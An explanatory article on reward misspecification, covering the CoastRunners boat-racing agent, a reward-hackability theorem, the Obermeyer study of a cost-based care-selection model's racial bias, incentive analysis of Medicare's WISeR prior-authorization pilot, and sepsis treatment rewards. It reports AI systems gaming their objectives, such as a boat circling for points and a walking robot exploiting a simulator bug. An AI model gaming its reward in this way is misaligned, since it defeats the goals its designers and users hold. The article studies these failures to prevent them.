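# Reward misspecification in deployed systems: medicine, recommendation and financial markets

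## What it means for a system to have the wrong objective

Reward misspecification is a difference between a machine learning system's objective and the goal of the people who set it, which can lead the system to do the wrong thing. A machine learning system gets its behaviour from data or trial and error, not from rules that a programmer wrote one by one, but its designers still have to choose a quantity, called the objective or reward, for training to maximise. Hospitals, social media companies and trading firms all run such systems. In each case, what people care about is hard to measure, while something close to it (a bill, a click, a day's gain) is already recorded.

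Designers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. For example, a teacher wants pupils to learn the material but cannot observe learning directly, so the teacher gives marks for correct homework. A pupil can earn those marks by copying from another student, as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind. Each habit a pupil might adopt (study first, copy everything, copy only the hard questions) is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Copying is reward hacking because it raises the proxy, the mark, and defeats the intended goal, learning. Marks track learning fairly well in a class where nobody copies, which is why the teacher trusts them, but they become less reliable when pupils look for the easiest way to get a high mark.

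Reinforcement learning automates that search. A system tries actions, or learns from records of past actions, and comes to prefer those that were followed by higher reward. Many deployed systems are simpler and only make predictions. They are trained to reduce the error in predicting a recorded outcome, called the label, so the choice of label matters in the same way as the choice of reward in reinforcement learning.

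OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early case, in which the company's researchers used reinforcement learning to train a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap to the moment they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

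Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the specification of the task rather than to the learning algorithm, which worked as intended. They trace the boat's circling to reward shaping, which adds small rewards along the way because a system rewarded only at the finish line may never reach it. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the added rewards are "potential-based", meaning that every position has a value and the reward for a move equals the change in value (with an adjustment if later rewards count for less). A boat that circles back to its starting point then gains nothing from the loop. In CoastRunners, however, the targets reappeared, so every lap added points.

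### Wrong weights, wrong concept, narrow scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort the nine flawed rewards that they tested in simulations into three kinds.

An objective is misweighted when it includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative weights. Suppose a hospital tunes a discharge system on bed-days saved and readmissions. The doctors consider one readmission as bad as losing eight bed-days, but the objective counts it as three. Sending ten patients home a day early saves ten bed-days and leads to two readmissions. Using the doctors' weights, the result is 10 − 16 = −6. Under the objective it is 10 − 6 = +4, so the system learns to discharge those patients early. Once someone notices the error, they can correct it by changing the readmission weight from three to eight.

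An ontological misspecification replaces the intended concept with a different one. Suppose a social media company wants people to find posts that are worth their time, and sets its feed to maximise minutes spent. One user finds a friend's news in four minutes and leaves content. Another scrolls for forty minutes, finds nothing worthwhile and leaves annoyed. The second visit scores ten times as high. Changing the objective's weights would not help, because minutes are its only term. Pan and colleagues give a similar case, in which engineers fall back on clicks or watch time because users' well-being is difficult to measure.

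A reward is misspecified in scope when it measures the right thing over too little time or space. Suppose a trading desk wants profit and scores its system on each trade's profit at the close of the day, ignoring later gains and losses. A position that gains $2,000 by the close and loses $5,000 overnight then goes into the training record as a success.

The borders between these kinds are not sharp. A consideration that designers leave out could be treated as one with a weight of zero, yet Pan and colleagues class a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost as ontological. For someone repairing an objective, the label matters less than the work required. Changing the weights is easy, but wider measurement takes money and time, and a wrong concept may have no good replacement if nobody knows how to measure what the designers want.

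### Hackable objectives

Could a careful designer find a proxy that is imperfect but safe? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average under one objective, and J₂(π) for the total it earns under another. The two objectives are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

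J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of objectives is hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise one objective and lower the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. Two policies that score equally on one objective but differently on the other do not make the pair hackable.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. Two simplified proxies look reasonable. One counts only the attic and the bedroom, and the other counts only the attic.

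| Policy | Intended goal (all rooms count) | Proxy A (attic and bedroom count) | Proxy B (attic counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Under proxy B, switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic alone raises the score from 0 to 1 while the owner's value falls from 2 to 1, so proxy B and the intended goal are hackable. Proxy A gives the first two rows the same score, but its score never rises while the owner's value falls.

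Proxy A becomes hackable too if the robot can choose between actions at random. If each day the robot cleans only the attic with probability 0.9 and the whole house with probability 0.1, its average score under proxy A is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and its average value to the owner is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen every day scores 1 under the proxy and is worth 2 to the owner. Switching from that policy to the random one therefore raises the proxy score and lowers the true value.

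Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions at random with any probabilities), a pair of objectives is unhackable only in the trivial cases where one objective gives every policy the same score or the two rank all policies identically. The reason is geometric. Each policy can be described by how often it leads to each action in each situation. The total reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so an objective amounts to a direction in which scores rise. If two objectives point in different directions and neither is flat, some small change in policy raises the score on one and lowers it on the other, and a set of policies with room to move in every direction will contain that change. This room remains even if the set is limited to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to policies that are almost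 deterministic.

A finite set of policies may not include two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set, some non-constant proxy ranks the policies differently from the true objective and is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result, which fails when the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line, as they must when there are only two policies. With two policies, a proxy can only favour the better one, favour the worse one or rate them equally.

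Having few available actions does not by itself make a system safe, because the theorem on finite lists concerns policies, and a few actions can produce many policies. A system that can only raise an alert or stay silent, and that distinguishes ten types of patient, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies and 523,776 pairs of policies to compare. If it may alert at random with any probability, the result for stochastic policies applies in full. A hospital that lets its system choose among three written protocols has only three pairs to check. Even then, the finite result guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, which may not be the one already in use. Checking that proxy requires an estimate of how well each policy does on the intended goal, which was hard to measure in the first place.

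A deployer has less reason to worry than the theorem might suggest. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking." The definition treats both directions of disagreement between the proxy and the true objective alike, so it also counts very good behaviours that the proxy scores badly. For example, it would count a dishwashing robot solving climate change, which is unlikely to happen by accident and would not be a harm to guard against. The definition also doesn't separate disappointing results from harmful ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a result can fall short of the best possible outcome and still be a benefit. They judge benefit and detriment against the value people would have had with no system deployed. By that standard, every row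 of the table is a success if nobody would have cleaned otherwise, because a robot that cleans only the attic is better than no robot.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more practical definition, which starts from a base policy, such as the way people drive now. A proxy is a quantity that correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. Average speed, for example, is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive in the usual way. The definition explains how competent designers come to choose bad objectives. They find a solid correlation in records of ordinary behaviour, then train a system that behaves differently. The definition also gives deployers a usable test, which is whether the new system does better than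 current practice on the outcome that matters.

### Whose goal the objective misses

A system's intended goal is the goal of whoever sets its objective, and that party may want something that is bad for other people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, therefore distinguish direct alignment, which is whether a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, which is whether it pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting everybody it affects. In their example, a developer, Mark, builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. The software is the same in both versions of the example, but in one Mark is dismayed because the objective was too narrow for what he wanted, and in the other he learns of the polarisation and does not change course.

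A system can have the wrong objective in two ways. In a proxy fault, the system's measure misses the deployer's own aim, so the deployer is dismayed to learn of the harm. In a conflict of aims, the deployer is unmoved because the aim itself runs against the interests of the people affected. Outsiders can learn little from the code about which fault a system has, but they can learn a good deal from what the deployer did after the harm came to light. A system can also have both faults. For example, a feed tuned for clicks may serve its owner's revenue badly, and that revenue may come at the users' expense anyway.

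A system can harm someone without creating a conflict of this kind. Korinek and Balwit note that a company whose AI system wins customers from a rival harms that rival, but that society permits this as long as consumers benefit and the company obeys the law. In financial markets, where one side's gain is often the other side's loss, whether a loss counts as such a conflict depends largely on whether the rules allow it.

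The distinction supports a serious objection to the whole literature on reward design. Many of the harms it cites may come from conflicts of aims, which a better-designed reward would not cure. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, treat the spread of extremist content on engagement-driven platforms as misspecification because the ideal objective "would presumably be" to maximise engagement without radicalising anyone. The classification depends on that assumption. If a company wanted engagement and knowingly accepted the radicalisation, its objective was correct from its own point of view, and more skilful engineers would only have served the same aim more efficiently. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons from aviation, nuclear power, manufacturing and finance, extends the criticism to technical fixes in general. It attributes harm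 to the interaction of people, technology, organisations, incentives and governance, and it favours organisational measures: senior safety posts, traceable processes and honest review after near misses.

A company will not usually correct an aim that suits it, so Korinek and Balwit look to laws, social norms and markets to resolve conflicts between its aims and society's. Reward design still matters. If a regulator starts to fine platforms for a particular harm, the platforms will want to avoid it, which narrows the conflict, but their engineers still have to represent the harm in the objective with something they can measure. They may well choose a poor proxy, and the system could then keep causing the harm even though the platform wants to avoid it.

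### Failures that are not misspecification

Systems also fail while pursuing a good objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems fail, argues that we should trace an observed failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction before blaming the objective. It adds that whether an incomplete objective is dangerous depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions available.

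Calculating how the bad behaviour scores on the objective, using correct records, can often distinguish a wrong objective from other faults. The circling boat scored very well, so its objective was wrong. A trading program that loses money because a software error sends every order twice scores badly on profit, so the fault is in the software. A dosing model trained on data from adults will predict poorly for children by its own measure, which is a failure in unfamiliar conditions. If a laboratory stored some of its glucose readings in the wrong units, the fault is in the data, and a model may fit the stored numbers closely but miss the real ones.

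Some cases fit more than one of these categories. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited a bug in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding. They think the underlying problem was the designers' false assumption about the simulated physics. Checking the score leads to the same conclusion, because sliding earned a high reward.

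Writers disagree about whether a system that learns from biased data has the wrong objective. Korinek and Balwit imagine a résumé screener that picks up racial bias from past records, and they classify it as a faulty implementation of a sound goal. Rudner and Toner discuss a real screener at Amazon that gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and they call it misspecification. Amazon's engineers had trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired before, so it learned to find candidates who resembled past hires, while the company wanted strong candidates. Misspecification is the better description of the Amazon case, because a flawless list of everyone Amazon ever hired would have taught the model the same preference more exactly. When better data of the same kind makes the problem worse, the problem is the label. The same test applies to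 a health system that predicts patients' costs to identify who needs care.

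## Deciding who gets care: cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. These programmes provide a dedicated team of nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial prediction models to help decide who should get them. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such models to about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores, inputs and objective of one widely used model, which outsiders can rarely do, and compared them with what later happened to the patients.

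A health system wants to give the programme's places to the patients who would benefit most. Finding them would mean estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Because this is difficult, health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. Developers then need a recorded number to represent need, and this model's manufacturer chose a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The objective therefore uses cost as a stand-in for need, which is itself a stand-in for benefit.

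The model's inputs come from a year of insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. They do not include race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th, it gave the primary care doctor some background information and asked the doctor to consider the programme.

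Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. Among patients scoring at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed that, at equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier diabetes research, the difference in average blood sugar alone would imply a 30 percent difference in death rates.

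To measure how much the gap affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a selection without it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The manufacturer could have tested this model carefully and found nothing wrong. One standard test is calibration across groups, which asks whether patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. Write R for the score and Y for the outcome. The model is calibrated between White patients (W) and Black patients (B) if

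E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B],

where E means the average. When Y is cost, the two sides are nearly equal. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. When Y is the number of chronic conditions, the equation fails at the scores that matter for enrolment.

Both results can hold because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely reasons from earlier research: difficulty arranging transport, time off work and child care, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

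Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year. The other cannot easily leave work for appointments and will cost $10,200. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $11,000, a perfect predictor will always select the first patient and leave out the second. A less accurate predictor would sometimes select the second patient by mistake. The problem is therefore the use of cost as the label, and more accurate cost data would make the omission more consistent.

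### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They compared the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent, using records they had held back from training.

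| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models look fairly similar in the middle columns. Each does best on the label it was trained to predict and reasonably well on the others. They differ far more in the last column, which a developer comparing accuracy would have no particular reason to calculate.

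Even the chronic-conditions model falls well short of the simulation's 46.5 percent. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, while the retrained model had to predict them. The 46.5 percent therefore measures the size of the disparity and is not a forecast of what a new label would achieve.

Care management programmes exist partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. They note that an industry evaluation of the ten most widely used models also judged accuracy by cost. But an insurer that cared only about savings would do better to predict avoidable cost, because care management prevents the crises that put people in hospital while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Predicting avoidable cost instead of total cost also raises the Black share of the top group from 14.1 to 21.0 percent. Choosing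 between avoidable cost and chronic conditions is harder, because it depends on how much the health system values savings relative to health.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions for most patients, but they corrected only a small part of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, keeping its actual enrolment rate for each band, the figure would have been 18.3 percent. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band, the figure would have been 26.9 percent.

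After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. Because the company checked the criticism and helped to fix the problem, it probably did not want the outcome, which suggests a faulty proxy rather than a conflict of aims. The fault was also easier to repair than most of its kind, since hospitals already held the health data that the new label required.

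### A label check that a hospital can run

A hospital can use a purchased model's scores and its own patient records to repeat most of this analysis, without seeing the model's code.

1. Write down what the programme should do for patients, without borrowing the terms of the label. "Prevent emergency admissions among people with several chronic illnesses" is a goal, while "find high-cost patients" only restates the label.
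2. Take the scores that the model gave at some past date, and collect what happened to the same patients over the following year. Use medical records as well as bills, including chronic conditions, blood pressure, laboratory results and emergency admissions.
3. Sort the patients into bands by score, with one band at the enrolment cut-off. Within each band, compare the average health of groups that may differ in their access to care, for example by race, type of insurance, language or distance from the hospital.
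4. Make the same comparison for the label. If patients with equal scores have equal costs but unequal health, the label is at fault. If their costs differ too, the model also predicts its own label badly for one group, which is a separate problem.
5. Train versions of the model on two or three other labels with the same inputs, or ask the vendor to do so. Compare which patients each version would select, as well as how accurate it is.
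6. Compare the patients whom doctors enrolled with those the model recommended, to find out how much the doctors' judgement corrects.

Small hospitals will need wider bands. With 5,000 patients, the top 3 percent is 150 people, of whom 18 are Black if Black patients make up 12 percent of the group. If the number of chronic conditions typically varies by about 2.5 from patient to patient, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 1.2 conditions, which is larger than the gap Obermeyer and colleagues found. Using the top 10 percent cuts the margin to about 0.7.

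The health measures are also flawed. A count of diagnosed conditions depends on how often people see a doctor, so it understates illness in a group with poor access to care. In this case, the error probably made the measured gap too small. The programme may also have improved the health of the people it enrolled, which would distort a comparison near the cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues ran separate tests to rule out a large effect of this kind. Selecting patients by need, even with a better measure, assumes that the sickest benefit most. Some may be too ill for extra appointments to help. Finding out who benefits requires evidence about the effects of treatment, and a reward for treatment decisions needs the same evidence.

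### A payment rule as an objective

An objective can also be written into a contract, where it influences a system through the people who buy, adjust and run it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) is the US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Since January 1, 2026, it has tested such a contract in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In this pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), private companies use AI to help review doctors' requests for certain treatments, and CMS pays them a share of the money that Medicare does not spend as a result. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, estimates that the pilot affects 6.4 million people.

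The pilot extends prior authorization in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required it. Under prior authorization, a doctor asks an insurer to confirm that it will cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Doctors in the six states can treat patients without asking first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

CMS has a real problem to solve. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors and hospitals earn more by providing more, whether or not the patient benefits. This payment rule also has the wrong objective, but it encourages too much care instead of too little. In its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), CMS cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also reports that an earlier prior authorization scheme for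 non-emergency ambulance trips did not increase hospital admissions or deaths. For the pilot, CMS chose mostly elective treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds, and tried to exclude any that would be dangerous to delay.

CMS says that the pilot should direct spending towards care that improves patients' well-being and reduce care that they do not need. It pays the companies for something easier to count, which is requests that do not lead to a paid claim. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), as revised in May 2026, sets the payment for each qualifying denial at

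payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q.

B is the benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently paid in that area when a patient had the treatment, including other services on the same bill. The discount d is the share of such claims that Medicare's regular contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because the new companies did not cause those savings. The quality multiplier q is 100 percent for a company that earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 95 percent for one that earns 60 to 84 percent, and 90 percent for one that earns less.

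The company receives nothing if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the company approves it. It also loses the payment if Medicare refuses the claim and the doctor or patient wins an appeal, and CMS takes back any money already paid. The company earns only one payment if it denies the same request repeatedly within the 120 days. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists further safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every denial, doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment from a company or remove it from the pilot. The company also pays to review each resubmission, which CMS expects to encourage accurate decisions the first time.

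### When a wrongful denial still pays

Suppose the benchmark for a treatment is $2,000, the discount is 3 percent and the company has a full quality score. The company then earns $2,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 = $485 for a denial and nothing for an approval. It receives the same $485 whether the treatment was useless or necessary, unless somebody gets the denial reversed.

Let p be the chance that a wrongful denial is reversed, whether through resubmission or appeal, and let c be the extra cost to the company of denying the request, including the clinician's time and any later reviews. Before any effect on its quality score, the company gains from a wrongful denial when

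485 × (1 − p) > c.

If c is $100, the company gains as long as fewer than 79 percent of its wrongful denials are reversed. The threshold depends heavily on the price of the treatment.

| Benchmark | Payment for a denial that stands | A wrongful denial pays if the chance of reversal is below |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $72.75 | Never pays |
| $2,000 | $485 | 79% |
| $10,000 | $2,425 | 96% |

The benchmarks and the $100 cost are invented, but the pattern follows from the rule. Payment rises with the price of the treatment, while the work of reviewing a request may not, so the temptation is greatest for expensive treatments.

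Taking the payment back after a successful appeal removes the gain from that one denial but adds no penalty. To remove the incentive, CMS would also have to charge the company for each reversal. Ignoring review costs, the charge would need to exceed $485 × (1 − p) / p, where p is the share of wrongful denials that doctors overturn. That is about $728 per reversal if doctors overturn 40 percent of wrongful denials, and $4,365 if they overturn only 10 percent.

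The quality multiplier is a weak deterrent to wrongful denials on its own. For example, a company might earn $485,000 by correctly denying 1,000 requests. If it wrongly denied another 200 and 80 of those were reversed, it would be paid for 1,120 denials. Even in the lowest quality band, it would earn 1,120 × $485 × 0.9 = $488,880, slightly more than before, though extra review costs could wipe out the difference. CMS's power to withhold payment or end the contract is therefore a stronger deterrent, but only if audits find the wrongful denials.

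Appeals will miss many of them. Under the guide, a doctor whose request is turned down can appeal only after treating the patient anyway, billing Medicare and having the claim refused. A doctor unwilling to take that financial risk can resubmit the request, but if the patient gives up, there is no claim to appeal. The company keeps its payment, and the saving looks the same in the accounts as the saving from avoiding a useless operation.

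The 120-day limit creates another gap, because CMS treats a later request for the same treatment as a new one. Under the guide as written, a company that wrongly denies a treatment and approves it five months later appears to keep its payment for the denial, even though Medicare ends up paying for the treatment. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is an error of scope, because CMS measures the saving over too short a time.

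CMS also exempts doctors from review if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and the company approves at least 90 percent of them. Exemption saves these doctors paperwork and saves the company the work of reviewing their requests. But the company can no longer earn payments from those requests, and its own decisions determine which doctors qualify.

### How a contract could reach the model

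Nothing in CMS's documents or its publicly available correspondence with the companies shows that anyone trained a model to deny care. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (Bair, 2026) describes the pilot as AI-assisted review because clinicians take part in the decisions. A company could train its model only to predict whether a request meets Medicare's written criteria, and the model could do that well.

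The payment rule could still affect what the system does. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a request meets the criteria, and the company automatically approves requests above some threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. The company can raise that threshold from 80 to 95 percent without retraining the model, which sends more requests to people who can refuse them. Managers also decide how long clinicians spend on each case, how much paperwork is enough and which version of the software to keep. If they judge those choices by revenue, they put optimisation pressure on the whole operation, even though the model was never rewarded for denying requests.

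Retraining could build the incentive into the model. If a company trained a new version on past decisions and counted every denial that was never overturned as correct, the label would depend partly on who had the time and help to fight a denial. Patients whose doctors rarely contest decisions would appear to need less care, much as the cost label made patients who rarely saw specialists appear to need less.

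CMS uses unpaid claims as a proxy for waste, and a rise in wrongful denials would defeat its stated aim. But a company that wants revenue earns it through the formula, so a denial that harms a patient can still serve the company's aim. A flawed proxy in the agency's contract can therefore set the contractor's aims against those of patients. Clinician review may limit the damage, but doctors in the care-management programme corrected little of the model's error, and in WISeR the company pays for the clinician's time.

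### The first year of the pilot

The best evidence that the pilot changes medical practice is Neprash and Barnett's study, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises the results in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. Over the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 percent in the pilot states relative to other states, and the other targeted treatments fell by about 20 percent. The researchers also tracked treatments that CMS had planned to include but never did. Use of those treatments fell by 2 percent in the pilot states and rose by 5 percent elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant. Prior authorization therefore probably caused most of the fall in the targeted treatments.

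The effect weakened between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned what paperwork the companies wanted, or some patients may have received treatment later than they otherwise would have. These explanations have very different implications for savings. Neprash and Barnett could not determine whether the treatments patients did not receive would have been wasteful, so their finding shows the pilot's effect on the proxy but not on the goal.

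The savings may also be small at first. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, predicts a modest effect in the first year. Skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the targeted services. That spending has grown largely because prices rose, and prior authorization does not directly change prices.

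In May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it began. The health department had argued that the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged. The written criteria are the same, but the pilot transfers decisions from Medicare's regular contractors, whom CMS pays for the cost of their reviews, to companies that earn money by reducing spending. GAO based its conclusion partly on its finding that this transfer could affect which claims Medicare pays. It called the effect on coverage decisions unclear and did not find that wrongful denials had occurred.

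The programme started poorly, according to CMS letters that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters, and the Ohio company missed an extended deadline for its online portal. In Washington, CMS cited blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance. The New Jersey company accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, while the Arizona company blamed technical problems and a compressed start.

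Most of these failures do not look like reward misspecification. The backlogs were failures of execution, because an unanswered request earns the company nothing and lowers its quality score. The denial patterns in Washington are more worrying because the payment rule would reward them, although CMS's letter does not establish that the denials were wrong.

Delay harms patients whatever its cause. The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April, and the Office of Senator Cantwell's *Snapshot Report* published the results. According to Hanson, the hospitals had previously finished these procedures within roughly two weeks but were now waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. Cantwell opposes the pilot, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, so both had reasons to stress the problems. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior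 Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), written for the group that sued, finds reports of patient harm in the wider set of records. Hanson notes that the letters do not show how individual patients fared.

Opponents in Congress have not stopped the pilot. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, and a House committee's bill to cut off its funding stalled. The temporary spending law that left the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to stop it.

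CMS could learn more about wrongful denials from a random audit than from appeals. The company in the earlier example made 1,000 correct denials and 200 wrongful ones, of which 80 were reversed. Counting only reversals gives an error rate of 80 in 1,200, or about 7 percent. If independent clinicians reviewed a random 200 of the 1,200 decisions, they would find about 33 wrongful denials on average, an error rate of roughly 17 percent with a margin of about 5 points either way. The sample would include patients who gave up, who are missing from any count of successful appeals. CMS already audits the companies' decisions, and it plans to monitor emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths. But its quality multiplier currently reflects accuracy and timeliness, so a company's pay does not depend directly on whether the patients it turned down became sicker.

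## Writing the reward for a treatment policy

A model that selects patients for a programme ranks them once, but a treatment policy chooses a dose and then chooses again based on the patient's response, perhaps a dozen times or more. Its designers must therefore decide whether to reward it only at the end of the patient's stay or at each step. Researchers have worked on this problem most in sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure.

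Blood pressure often falls in sepsis. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of oxygen, while too much fluid can fill the lungs or injure the kidneys. Patients respond very differently to the same doses, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) notes that doctors have no universally agreed treatment.

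### Learning from old records

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy for dosing fluids and vasopressors that later studies still use as a benchmark. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked. Komorowski's team took the records of sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays, and cut each stay into four-hour windows. They sorted the patients' conditions into 750 groups with similar readings. For each group and each combination of doses, they estimated the probability of moving to every other group by counting how often patients had done so. An algorithm then searched for the doses most likely to keep patients alive for 90 days.

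The search works backwards from the outcome. Suppose survival is worth +100 and death −100, and 100 patients in one group received a low dose. Seventy then moved to a group whose patients average a final reward of 60, and thirty moved to a group whose patients average −20. The low dose is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 36. If a high dose split similar patients evenly between the same two groups, it would be worth 20, so the policy recommends the low dose. The algorithm repeats this calculation for every group and dose until the values settle. It does this without treating patients, which avoids dangerous experiments, but its estimates depend on which treatments doctors happened to try.

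Raghu and colleagues replaced the 750 groups with a neural network that takes 48 measurements directly as input. They trained it on 17,898 patients to choose among 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels.

Liu and colleagues criticise the AI Clinician for sorting patients into groups, which discards detail and may hide changes in a patient's condition. They also object that the policy ignores other important treatment, such as removing the source of the infection. They criticise the reward, survival at 90 days, because it depends on events after intensive care that the policy cannot influence and leaves out harms that doctors weigh, such as kidney failure.

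### Choosing what to reward

The case for rewarding survival alone is that survival is close to what everyone wants. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) calls such rewards simpler and less prone to misspecification than rewards built from organ-failure scores. But the algorithm gets only one number for a whole stay. A 72-hour record contains 18 decisions, one every four hours, and a final reward of +15 or −15 doesn't show which of them mattered. Depending on how sick they were to begin with, patients may also survive poor treatment or die despite excellent treatment. The reward is also the same for a patient who goes home well and one who leaves needing dialysis for life.

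Most designers therefore add measurements taken during treatment. The usual choices are lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, and the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores six organ systems from 0 to 4 each. Both provide feedback in every window, and doctors already use them to judge how a patient is doing.

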